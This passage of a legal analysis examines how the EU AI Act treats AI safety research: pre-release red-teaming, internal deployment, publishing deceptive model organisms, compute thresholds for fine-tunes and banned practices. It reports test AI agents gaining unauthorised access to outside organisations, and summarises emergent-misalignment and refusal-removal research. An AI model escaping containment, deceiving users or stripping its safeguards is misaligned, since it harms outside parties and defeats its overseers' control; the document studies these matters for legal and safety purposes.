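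A university that built the system solely for science might be free to go ahead, because it could rely on the exemption in Article 2(6), which makes no exception for real-world testing. Recital 25 calls for recognised ethical standards in all research, but the article does not require them. On this reading, the forum's members would have to rely on research ethics committees and data protection law for protection, and hardly at all on the AI Act. The legislators probably did not intend to give covert experiments on strangers more freedom than a supervised trial of exam software, but the text seems to allow it.

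The delay of the main high-risk duties until at least December 2027 does not appear to cover the rules on real-world testing, which are in a different chapter. Until those duties apply, a company that wants to test a hiring tool on real applicants has to follow Article 60, while a company that simply starts using one faces few of the high-risk duties.

### The duty to attack a model before releasing it

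The largest developers must red-team their models before release, even though Article 2(8) exempts testing at that stage. Under Recital 114, the evaluations that Article 55 requires, including adversarial testing, should take place "in particular" before a provider first places the model on the market.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments developers can use to show they comply with the Act, is more explicit. Its safety chapter, which Pistillo quotes, commits signatories to assessing and reducing systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. They agree to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to tell the AI Office how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source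 of systemic risk.

These duties are hard to reconcile with an Act that "does not apply" to testing before release, but there are at least three ways to do so.

The simplest way to reconcile Article 2(8) with Article 55 is to treat earlier testing as a condition of release. Article 55 begins to bind a developer when it places the model on the market, and a developer that has not tested the model by then cannot comply. A developer that abandons the model before release has no duty to test it. This reading gives effect to both articles, but it leaves the AI Office unable to act while a dangerous model is still in development.

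A company may also take on the earlier duties voluntarily by signing the Code. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot extend it. If Article 2(8) exempts a test, a promise in the Code to run it carefully might persuade the AI Office that the company takes its duties seriously, but breaking the promise would not by itself infringe the Act.

The last way Article 2(8) can stop applying depends on what counts as one model. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as the same model. On this view, a company that has released one version and is testing an improved version of it would be working on a model that is already on the market. Article 2(8) would no longer apply, and Article 55 would cover the tests in full. The argument is weaker for a model from an entirely new training run,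 whose behaviour is not yet known.

None of this puts a careful red team at legal risk. Article 55 creates legal risk for companies that fail to adversarially test their models or cannot show how they did it. The question now before the AI Office is whether companies are also at risk if they lose control of a test.

### Is a model in internal use already "in service"?

AI companies often use a model themselves long before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that a growing number of staff used them. In early 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If internal use counts as putting a model into service, the exemption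 in Article 2(8) can end well before public release.

Pistillo, who cites all three examples, bases his argument for this on the Act's definitions. Putting into service includes supply for the provider's "own use". He takes "supply" to mean making something available, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. If a company intends a coding agent for its own engineers, helping them is the agent's intended purpose. According to a Commission guide to EU product law, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it in the EU, which here would be the day an engineer in Dublin first opened the agent.

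His argument from consequences is also strong. If the Act covered internal systems except those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate the weaker technology and exempt the stronger.

There are good arguments on the other side:

- The definition requires own use "in the Union". A tool that only staff in San Francisco use does not obviously qualify, although the rule on output used in the EU might still catch it.
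- For models, only placing on the market counts, and the rule that building a model into an in-house system amounts to this appears only in recital 97.
- In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on any market.

Pistillo tries to answer the last objection by reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. The EU's deforestation regulation defines commercial activity to include such use, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list some internal uses as examples of placing on the market. But he concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and he prefers the argument from recital 97.

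The case for covering internal systems seems stronger than the case for covering internal models, because "own use" appears in an article and the rule about integrated models does not.

Both sides, including Pistillo, accept that work done before internal deployment is exempt, so attacking a new agent in a closed test environment does not put it into service. A red team that feeds the agent poisoned documents is not using it for its purpose, such as answering email or writing code.

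The exemption is harder to apply when the same people test and use a system at once, as Anthropic's phrase "provisional internal use and evaluation" suggests. An engineer who asks an unreleased agent to repair a real fault in the company's software, and records how well it did, has both tested the agent and benefited from its work. A sensible criterion is whether anybody relies on the output. If the repair goes into the company's software, the agent is in use, even if the engineer records the work as an evaluation. A company that wants to keep the exemption should therefore test the agent on copies of real tasks and discard the output.

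Ending the exemption would change little for many companies, because an ordinary AI office assistant is not high-risk. It would affect developers of the most capable models more, because if an unreleased model counts as being on the market, its developer must meet all the Article 55 obligations to the AI Office.

### The first enforcement test

In summer 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. OpenAI's testing affected Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and Anthropic's affected three other organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

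On 2 August, within days of Anthropic's announcement, the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order them to correct failures and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The Commission's notice about the new powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of control and AI acting outside human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

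The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

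Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic to the two incidents. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Accounts of the dates differ. Later coverage places the requests in October, and there may have been more than one round.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escape puts an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) includes his remarks in its summary of the Euronews report.

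The definition of putting into service supports him because it requires supply for an intended purpose. Nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face, and breaking into the company was not the intended purpose of any OpenAI product.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the AI Act during testing, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

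The comparison is of little help with the legal question, though it shows why people are worried. Biosafety rules apply to a laboratory while it is still storing the virus, so an escape is evidence that the laboratory broke a rule it already had to follow. Article 2(8) removes the AI Act's rules during the equivalent period, before anything escapes. The official would therefore have to give a legal reason why the rules apply again after an escape, and an effect on the market is not one of the events that end the exemption.

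Peter Van Dyck, a partner at A&O Shearman, told Sifted that the Act covers a lab if its model's outputs reach users in the EU. He was speaking of the Act's geographical reach in general. The rule he seems to have in mind applies when people in the EU use a system's output, and a company whose servers an agent breaks into is not using the agent's output.

The Commission could also argue that the agents were no longer in a laboratory or simulation, so the tests had become real-world tests, which Article 2(8) excludes from its exemption. This reading fits the purpose of the exclusion, which is to protect people who have not agreed to take part. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose, and an accident during some other test doesn't fit that definition well.

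A more promising theory is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Bloomberg's sources suggested this in a report of 4 December, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The escape itself would then not have to count as a release. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide models with systemic risk, and Article 55 obliges them to assess and reduce the risks of those models. If the models under test came from the same training runs as models on sale, the Commission could say that the duty applied to them all along. If they came from new training runs, Scannell's objection still applies.

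Any fine would also face the objection that both companies had disclosed the incidents before the Commission's power to fine began. The Commission would be in a stronger legal position if it relied on failures that continued after that date, or if it ordered the companies to change how they contain their tests.

According to Bloomberg, formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced proceedings or found that either company broke the Act.

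The official's position would make the legality of a red-teaming test depend partly on how it ends. Two laboratories could run the same attack with the same precautions, and only the one whose test ended badly would come under the Act. Bloomberg's theory is better in this respect because legality would depend on the precautions, which the researchers control. It would also mostly affect the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and would not change the legal position of a university with a small deceptive model on a sealed server.

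### Project D

Project D is the company that attacks its own agent before release, first in a simulated office and then on real accounts.

Article 2(8) exempts the tests in the simulated office, including those in which the agent leaks every document it can find. The exemption applies because the company has not sold the agent, its staff do not rely on it for their work, and the emails and colleagues are fake. The company should still keep records of the tests, since it may need them after release. If it is also the provider of a model with systemic risk, it has further reasons under Article 55 and the Code to run the tests and document them.

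Article 2(8) no longer applies once the agent moves from a simulation to real accounts, because it is then reading real employees' messages and replying to real customers, which is the job the company built it for. The legal consequences depend on what the company intends the agent to do.

An agent that works as a general office assistant is probably not high-risk. The Act then prescribes no procedure for the test, but the test may count as putting the agent into service because the agent cannot be tested under the conditions of Article 60. The main consequence is that, under Article 50, people who receive the agent's messages should be able to tell that an AI wrote them. A line at the foot of each email would be enough and would not spoil a test for data leaks.

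If the company intends the agent to screen job applications, it needs either a place in a sandbox or both an approved plan under Article 60 and the informed consent of everyone who takes part. Applicants may feel unable to refuse, in which case their consent is not free. The company would do better to ask volunteers to submit invented applications.

The company can also take a middle course, which most careful teams would probably choose anyway. It can open new accounts on live services, fill them with invented data, and let the agent write only to colleagues who have agreed to take part. This may or may not count as a simulated environment, since the services are real. But the test can harm hardly anyone outside it, and a regulator would have little reason to object.

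The remaining danger is that the agent reaches somebody else's system. The company should block this technically before the first test on a live service, rather than rely on an instruction to the agent. If the block fails, the company may face more serious problems than the argument over Article 2(8), because the other system's owner can invoke hacking law and sue for damages.

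## Publishing a test model: the open-source exemption and the rules on modified models

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, encourage authors to publish their models and code with their papers. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers who do this may lose the exemptions that protected them before they published the model.

Article 2(6) protects a model that researchers put into service for science, but uploading weights to a public repository or opening a demo to visitors may count as placing a model or system on the market. The pre-market testing exemption and the exclusion for unreleased general-purpose models would then end too. Wernick and Meding also worry that a laboratory could bring its whole project under the Act by sharing an early prototype with other scientists, even if it meant to comply before selling anything.

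Researchers could argue that publishing is part of research, so a model they release for other scientists still serves a scientific purpose. Wernick and Meding doubt this. They quote a dictionary definition of research as "systematic investigation or inquiry" and point out that a team can complete an investigation without uploading anything. That seems a narrow view of science, since Wang and colleagues needed access to published weights to discover that many model organisms were damaged. But the wording of Article 2(6) is a bigger obstacle, because even if publishing is research, the article refers only to putting a model into service.

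*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, offers a far more permissive reading, in which the Act adds no obligations when someone develops a general-purpose model "primarily" to release it as a scientific artifact. Article 2(6) is narrower, because it requires science to be the "sole" purpose. Hugging Face also has an interest in researchers uploading models freely.

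### Is a free upload a commercial activity?

A better defence is that the researchers have not placed anything on the market, because the Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act does not define that phrase, so lawyers turn to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), which explains terms that many EU product laws share.

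*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* quotes the Commission's description of commercial activity as providing goods in a "business related context". Authorities should decide case by case whether a supply meets this description, looking at how regularly the supplier provides the goods, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. Non-profit organisations can act in a business context, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally fall outside it.

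A university that uploads a model organism does well on most of these criteria. A deceptive model has no obvious customers, and the university publishes it so that others can repeat the experiment. Regularity is the weak point, because a group that releases dozens of models, as the AuditBench team did, is hardly an occasional supplier. The case is also weaker for a start-up that publishes a deceptive model to advertise its lie detector. If a university and a start-up publish together, it is unclear whose intentions count.

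Wernick and Meding prefer a much broader reading, in which "commercial" includes professional activity in general. They argue that a narrow reading would leave public bodies outside the rules, even though the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and many high-risk uses, such as policing and asylum decisions, are carried out by the state. They also note that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity only for deployers, which suggests that a provider need not be in business.

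Neither point is very convincing. A police force that builds a face-recognition system for its own officers puts the system into service, and the definition of that term does not require commercial activity. The Act would therefore apply to the police on either reading. The legislators may have given providers no personal exemption because they thought hobbyists did not need one, since someone who gives away a model outside any business has not placed it on the market.

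The other evidence is mixed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list uploading a model to a public repository as one way to place it on the market, with no exception for universities. But the Commission adds that readers should interpret the list in line with the Blue Guide and assess each case separately. A footnote is more encouraging for researchers. In it, the Commission explains that it changed its proposed size threshold for general-purpose models after a consultation. Several of the smaller models it had first used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research, and the Commission decided that these were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope of the AI Act".

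Two recitals also favour researchers. Under recital 103 of the AI Act, sharing AI components through open repositories should not in itself count as making money from them. Under a recital in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, supplying free and open-source software without monetising it is not a commercial activity. That recital does not govern the AI Act, but a court might well want to read the same words the same way in both laws. However, the law firm Cooley (2022) noted that the Commission had removed from the Blue Guide its earlier guidance that sales between consumers are generally not commercial, which makes it easier to argue that even private individuals can supply a market.

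A university that works alone and uploads a test model for free is probably not engaged in commercial activity, though no court has confirmed this.

The two broader defences, freedom of science and the idea that product law covers only finished products, offer less protection. Wernick and Meding reject the suggestion that academic publication falls outside the Act because Article 2(6) does not mention it. Freedom of science could still matter in a close case, because the Blue Guide leaves the meaning of "commercial" to case-by-case judgement, and a judge unsure whether an upload is commercial would have a constitutional reason to favour the scientist.

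The argument that unfinished products fall outside the Act is weak for language models. The Act regulates general-purpose models because other companies build them into their own products, so being unfinished cannot be enough to put a model outside the Act. The argument is stronger for a rough research demo, but the Blue Guide's criteria for commercial activity lead to the same result without requiring anyone to decide when an AI system is finished.

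### When a fine-tuned model counts as a new one

The dispute over commercial activity may not matter for most model organisms, because the researcher has not become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

The European Commission measures models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train them. In its guidelines, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication, so a huge model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile small one may be. A laboratory that trains a small language model from scratch may stay below this threshold. One example in the guidelines is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to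 train.

Most safety researchers start from somebody else's model, and the Act does not specify when a downstream modifier, someone who changes another party's model, becomes a provider. According to the Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is the amount of compute used for the modification.

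| What the modifier knows about the original model | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| Its training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Not its compute, but that it has no systemic risk | One third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² |
| Not its compute, but that it has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure comes from the Act itself, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For ordinary models, only compute that directly updates the parameters counts. For models with systemic risk, the modifier must also count compute used to generate private training data, but not compute used for evaluations or red-teaming, so a safety team's testing doesn't bring the model closer to the threshold.

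Some researchers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's online service and never hold the weights. Who counts as having modified the model then depends on the circumstances. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor, which would usually favor treating the developer as the modifier.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has fairly light duties if the original model has no systemic risk. The documentation, copyright policy and training data summary need to cover only the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties of a frontier developer.

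Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates these guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown describes the same threshold of 10²³ FLOP, so its July 2026 date looks like a one-year error rather than evidence of a revision. There is no sign that the Commission has changed the one-third rule.

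### How far below the threshold a model organism falls

For language models of the usual design, the Commission suggests estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate how the parameters should change.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Suppose a laboratory repeats this with one of the models in the Commission's annex, which has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. If each example is 500 tokens long and the laboratory goes through the examples once, it trains on 3 million tokens.

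- Original training: 6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP
- Threshold, one third of that: ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 1.54 billion × 3 million ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of about two million. The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the amount of text. To become a provider, the laboratory would have to fine-tune on 6 trillion tokens, or 12 billion examples of this length.

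The assumed length of the examples makes little difference. If they were 2,000 tokens long and the laboratory trained on them ten times, the compute used would still be 1/50,000 of the threshold.

The number of parameters does matter under the fallback thresholds. If the laboratory used a 70-billion-parameter model and could not estimate its original training compute, fine-tuning on the same 3 million tokens would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is about 1/26,000 of the fallback threshold for models without systemic risk.

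### Is compute the right measure?

The insecure-code experiment is famous because a small amount of training changed the model's behavior so much. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues observed misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a wider set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

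In the control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Two fine-tunes of roughly the same size can therefore produce one model that is broadly misaligned and another that mostly is not, which is an even bigger problem for a compute threshold.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also describes a way to produce the effect without any training. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. When they removed it throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, misalignment rose with the amount added, to as much as 45.4%. Under the Commission's method, the training compute for that change would be zero.

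The European Commission's guidelines use compute as an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Compute is clearly a poor measure of how a model behaves, but the Commission did not choose it to measure behavior, and a model that starts to praise dictators has not necessarily become more general or more capable. The Commission also reasons that a modifier who uses this much compute has probably used a lot of new data, so it makes sense to ask for a copyright policy and a summary of that data. There is little reason to ask for either when the new data is only six thousand examples of bad code.

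A test based on behaviour would be much worse for safety researchers than one based on compute. They set out to change how a model behaves, so a successful model organism would almost always make its creator a provider. The resulting paperwork would do little to make the model safer. Researchers can also calculate compute before training, but they may not know how a model will behave until training is finished.

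Agreeing on a measure of behaviour would also be hard. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models across thirteen fine-tuning datasets and eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could be misaligned in entirely different ways, so a regulator would need several measurements and a separate limit for each. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

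The compute threshold is hardest to defend for models with systemic risk. Someone could use a small fine-tune to remove a very capable open-weight model's refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks. This might increase the danger to the public without changing the model's capabilities, and the person would have used far less than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

One answer is that the original developer should anticipate modifications that take little compute. The Commission makes those who carry out large modifications responsible for them partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how these will change the model's risk. This implies that the original provider should account for smaller changes when assessing that risk. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this, since they used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict its alignment scores afterward.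 Their result suggests that a developer could check how easily its model would become misaligned.

The European Commission could also depart from its rule, since the one-third figure is only indicative. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, accepts that few modifications currently meet it, and says that its approach may change. For now, though, researchers can rely on the rule with some confidence, because the Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

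A sensible reform would keep using compute to decide when paperwork is required and add a separate test for modifications that make a systemic-risk model more dangerous. That test would need to exempt researchers who keep the modified model secure, or it would cover people who study how safeguards fail.

### What an open-source licence changes

The open-source exemption for models matters mainly to a laboratory that trains a large model from scratch or heavily modifies one, and whose release counts as commercial. Such a laboratory has the duties of a provider, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) remove some of them.

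| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Risk assessment, red-teaming, incident reports, security | Does not apply | Applies |

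The provider must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use. Anyone can then examine the model, which is why the legislators dropped the duties to document it. But people can learn little from the weights about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Openness helps outsiders study such a model but does not prevent misuse. A developer also cannot take back published weights if a serious danger emerges later. It therefore makes sense for the developer to assess the risks before release, whatever the licence.

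Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it without payment. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, or requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. The model also does not qualify if the developer makes money from access through advertising or by collecting personal data.

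A laboratory that publishes a model organism under a research-only licence forfeits the open-source exemption in Article 53(2). Such a licence is otherwise the obvious choice for a deceptive model, because it bars people from putting the model into a product. It also helps to show that the laboratory's purpose is scientific, which could strengthen its claim under Article 2(6).

The Commission allows a licence to include specific terms restricting uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and must not unfairly target particular groups. The developer may also verify users' identities before they download the model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It should use their personal data only to keep the model secure.

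A laboratory could therefore forbid users from connecting its deceptive model to live email accounts, or from letting it talk to members of the public who have not agreed to take part in a study, but it could not simply write "for research only". The two approaches differ little in practice for a model that is useful only for research, but terms that prohibit specific dangerous uses have a better chance of qualifying for the exemption than terms that list permitted ones.

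The choice of base model can limit how a laboratory licenses a test model. The Hugging Face guide lists Llama 3-8B as a model without a free and open-source licence, and a laboratory that builds on Llama must pass on Meta's terms. Qwen 3 14B, the other base model in AuditBench, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which the guide describes as likely to qualify as free and open-source.

A laboratory loses very little, however, by choosing a research-only licence for an ordinary model organism. If its fine-tuning stays far below the one-third threshold, it is not a provider and has no duties to be exempted from, so it can choose whichever licence best discourages misuse. Neither kind of licence will stop someone willing to ignore it, and a laboratory with a dangerous model should therefore consider sharing it only with researchers it knows.

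Article 2(12), the open-source exemption for systems, takes a system out of the Act altogether, unless the system is prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency duties under Article 50. Those exceptions cover nearly all the systems on which the Act imposes serious duties. The law firm Orrick calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). It might help someone who publishes an automated tool for searching a model's training data, but not the publisher of a chatbot.

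The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Unlike Article 2(12), this exclusion has no exception for chatbots or high-risk systems, but it requires the supply to be non-commercial, which Article 2(12) does not. A university that gives away a test model under an open licence would probably not be liable under the Directive, but a company that built the same model into a product could be liable for harm the product caused.

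### Project B

In Project B, the university laboratory uploads the weights of its deceptive model and opens a web page where visitors can talk to it.

The laboratory fine-tuned another developer's model with a tiny fraction of the original compute, so under the Commission's criterion it has not become the provider of a general-purpose model. Weights uploaded without an interface are probably not an AI system, so the duties for systems do not apply. Both conclusions hold even if Wernick and Meding are right that an academic upload is a commercial activity.

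The laboratory would also be fairly well protected if a court rejected the one-third rule, because recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. The laboratory would have to describe a few thousand training examples and adopt a copyright policy for them, which would be inconvenient but little reason to abandon the release.

Wernick and Meding suggest publishing only the weights to reduce risk, because the high-risk rules apply to systems. They also suggest stating that the intended purpose is scientific research and labelling such releases "pre-compliant research publications". They warn that a label may not help if the model poses obvious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The laboratory should also check whether the repository adds a chat box to the model's page, since that could turn the upload into a demo.

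The web page is harder to keep outside the Act because the one-third rule applies only to models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company that modifies an existing generative system, perhaps with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of a new system, no matter how little compute it used. A laboratory that builds a chat page around a modified model is in a similar position.

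The laboratory also cannot rely on the absence of commercial activity, because supplying a system to a deployer for first use counts as putting it into service, whether or not the supply is commercial. Some visitors will be researchers or journalists who use the demo in their work, which makes them deployers.

Article 2(6) could still apply if the demo served only science, but a page open to everybody also serves to inform or entertain the public. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq about the Commission's draft guidelines, developers of research systems must comply with Article 50 if people also use their outputs outside research. William Fry notes that open-source systems remain fully subject to Article 50, so an open-source licence does not exempt the demo.

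The laboratory therefore has two transparency duties. Under Article 50(1), it must design the demo so that visitors know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It should put the notice on the page, outside the conversation, because a model trained to deceive may claim to be human. It should also state in the notice that the model lies, although the Act does not require this.

Article 50(2) is more demanding, requiring the laboratory to mark generated text in a machine-readable way so that others can detect that it is artificial. Adding a hidden signal to text is technically harder than adding a notice to a page, and it could interfere with the behaviour the demo is meant to show. The European Commission says this duty does not cover source code, so a deceptive chatbot would need to mark its output but a demo that only wrote insecure code would not.

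A laboratory outside the EU may have the same duties if people in the EU use the demo. The European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not trigger them for a foreign provider. But a laboratory can easily foresee visits from the EU if its page is open to the whole world, so a Canadian laboratory would be safer if it blocked visitors from the EU or complied with Article 50.

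The simplest solution is to replace the live demo with recorded conversations, clearly labelled as a deceptive model's output. Readers can see how the model behaves without anyone supplying them with a system. If other scientists need to question the model themselves, the laboratory can give them individual accounts and limit the demo to research. The laboratory would then have a good argument under Article 2(6). The public would lose the chance to try the model, but researchers could still download the weights and repeat the experiment.

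## Tests that involve banned systems or illegal material

A researcher who supplies no AI has few duties under the AI Act, but Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, can still apply to her. For most of these practices, Article 5 bans using a system as well as placing it on the market or putting it into service. A researcher who runs someone else's banned system to learn how it works may therefore breach the Act as a deployer.

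Wernick and Meding warn that research can involve banned practices. Their examples are Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2008 photograph collection that became a standard dataset for face recognition, and Kosinski's 2021 paper on facial recognition. Researchers who study deceptive models are more likely to run into the ban on harmful manipulation.

### A model trained to manipulate people

Suppose a university laboratory trains a chatbot to talk people into bad financial decisions, to test whether a monitoring tool detects the manipulation. Article 2(6), the exemption for systems built solely for science, contains no exception for prohibited practices. The legislators included one in Article 2(12), the exemption for open-source systems, so they could have kept Article 5 in force for scientific systems too.

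The main counterargument rests on the words "put into service". Wernick and Meding think the scientific exemption covers only that act, and Article 5 lists "use" separately. A regulator could add that Article 5 protects people from serious harm, so courts should read any exception to it narrowly. But putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, so this reading would oddly let the laboratory supply itself with the manipulative chatbot but not switch it on. The better reading is that the exemption covers the laboratory's experiments with its own model.

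The research exemption does not cover commercial products. For example, a companion app that manipulates lonely customers into spending money was not developed for science, and the exemption for pre-market testing ended when the app went on sale. A researcher who wants to study the app must rely on the wording of the ban, which applies only if the manipulation materially distorts somebody's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Running the app against simulated customers distorts nobody's behaviour. A strict regulator might answer that these conditions describe the app in general and not the particular test, but would find it hard to identify a victim. A covert experiment on real customers would be far riskier.

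Other bans don't require harm. Article 5 forbids using AI to build face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately, so a researcher who tests someone else's scraper on the open internet could breach the ban without hurting anyone.

### The ban that began on 2 December 2026

In January 2026 xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people who had not consented, and some countries blocked it, according to a PBS report listed on Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images. In July the European Union added two prohibitions to Article 5, one on realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person who has not consented and one on child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice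 from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that both bans cover supply and use.

| Conduct | When the new rules ban it |
|---|---|
| Supplying a system intended to generate the material | In every case, subject to the exceptions below |
| Supplying any other system | If it can foreseeably and repeatedly generate the material without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
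| Using a system | If the user's purpose is to generate the material |

The second row also covers ordinary image generators. Under recital 12, safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking its output. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

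A laboratory that publishes an image model's weights can do little to correct the model afterwards. The recital partly allows for this by mentioning open-source releases and requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer distributes the system. It does not settle whether fine-tuning away a model's refusals counts as a "significant technical modification". If so, the original developer is not responsible for the result. Otherwise, because fine-tuning is cheap and common, almost any open image model might need safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

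Most model organisms fall well outside this ban because they are language models, and the new rules concern images, video, audio and live performances. The university's deceptive chatbot in Project A raises no issue under these rules because it produces only text.

### What the amending act offers testers

The legislators did not give testers a general exception. The ban on abuse material has a proviso for cases where a "without right" defence applies under national law. That phrase comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish intentional conduct "without right" and so lets them provide defences. Recital 13 gives examples of activities the ban should not prevent, including the "legitimate use" of a system in red-teaming and evaluation to check whether it complies with the ban.

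The article makes the exception depend on national law, so the recital does not protect a red-teamer in a country whose criminal code has no suitable defence. The recital is also narrow because it covers assessing compliance. A company checking its own image generator is doing that, but a scientist studying why refusal training wears off in general may not be.

Article 2(8) exempts testing before release from the whole AI Act, including the new bans. After release, an outsider who deliberately tries to defeat the safeguards is probably using the system "for the purpose of" generating the material, even if she only wants to learn whether she can. Recital 12 excludes accidental generation but includes users who circumvent preventive measures, as she does.

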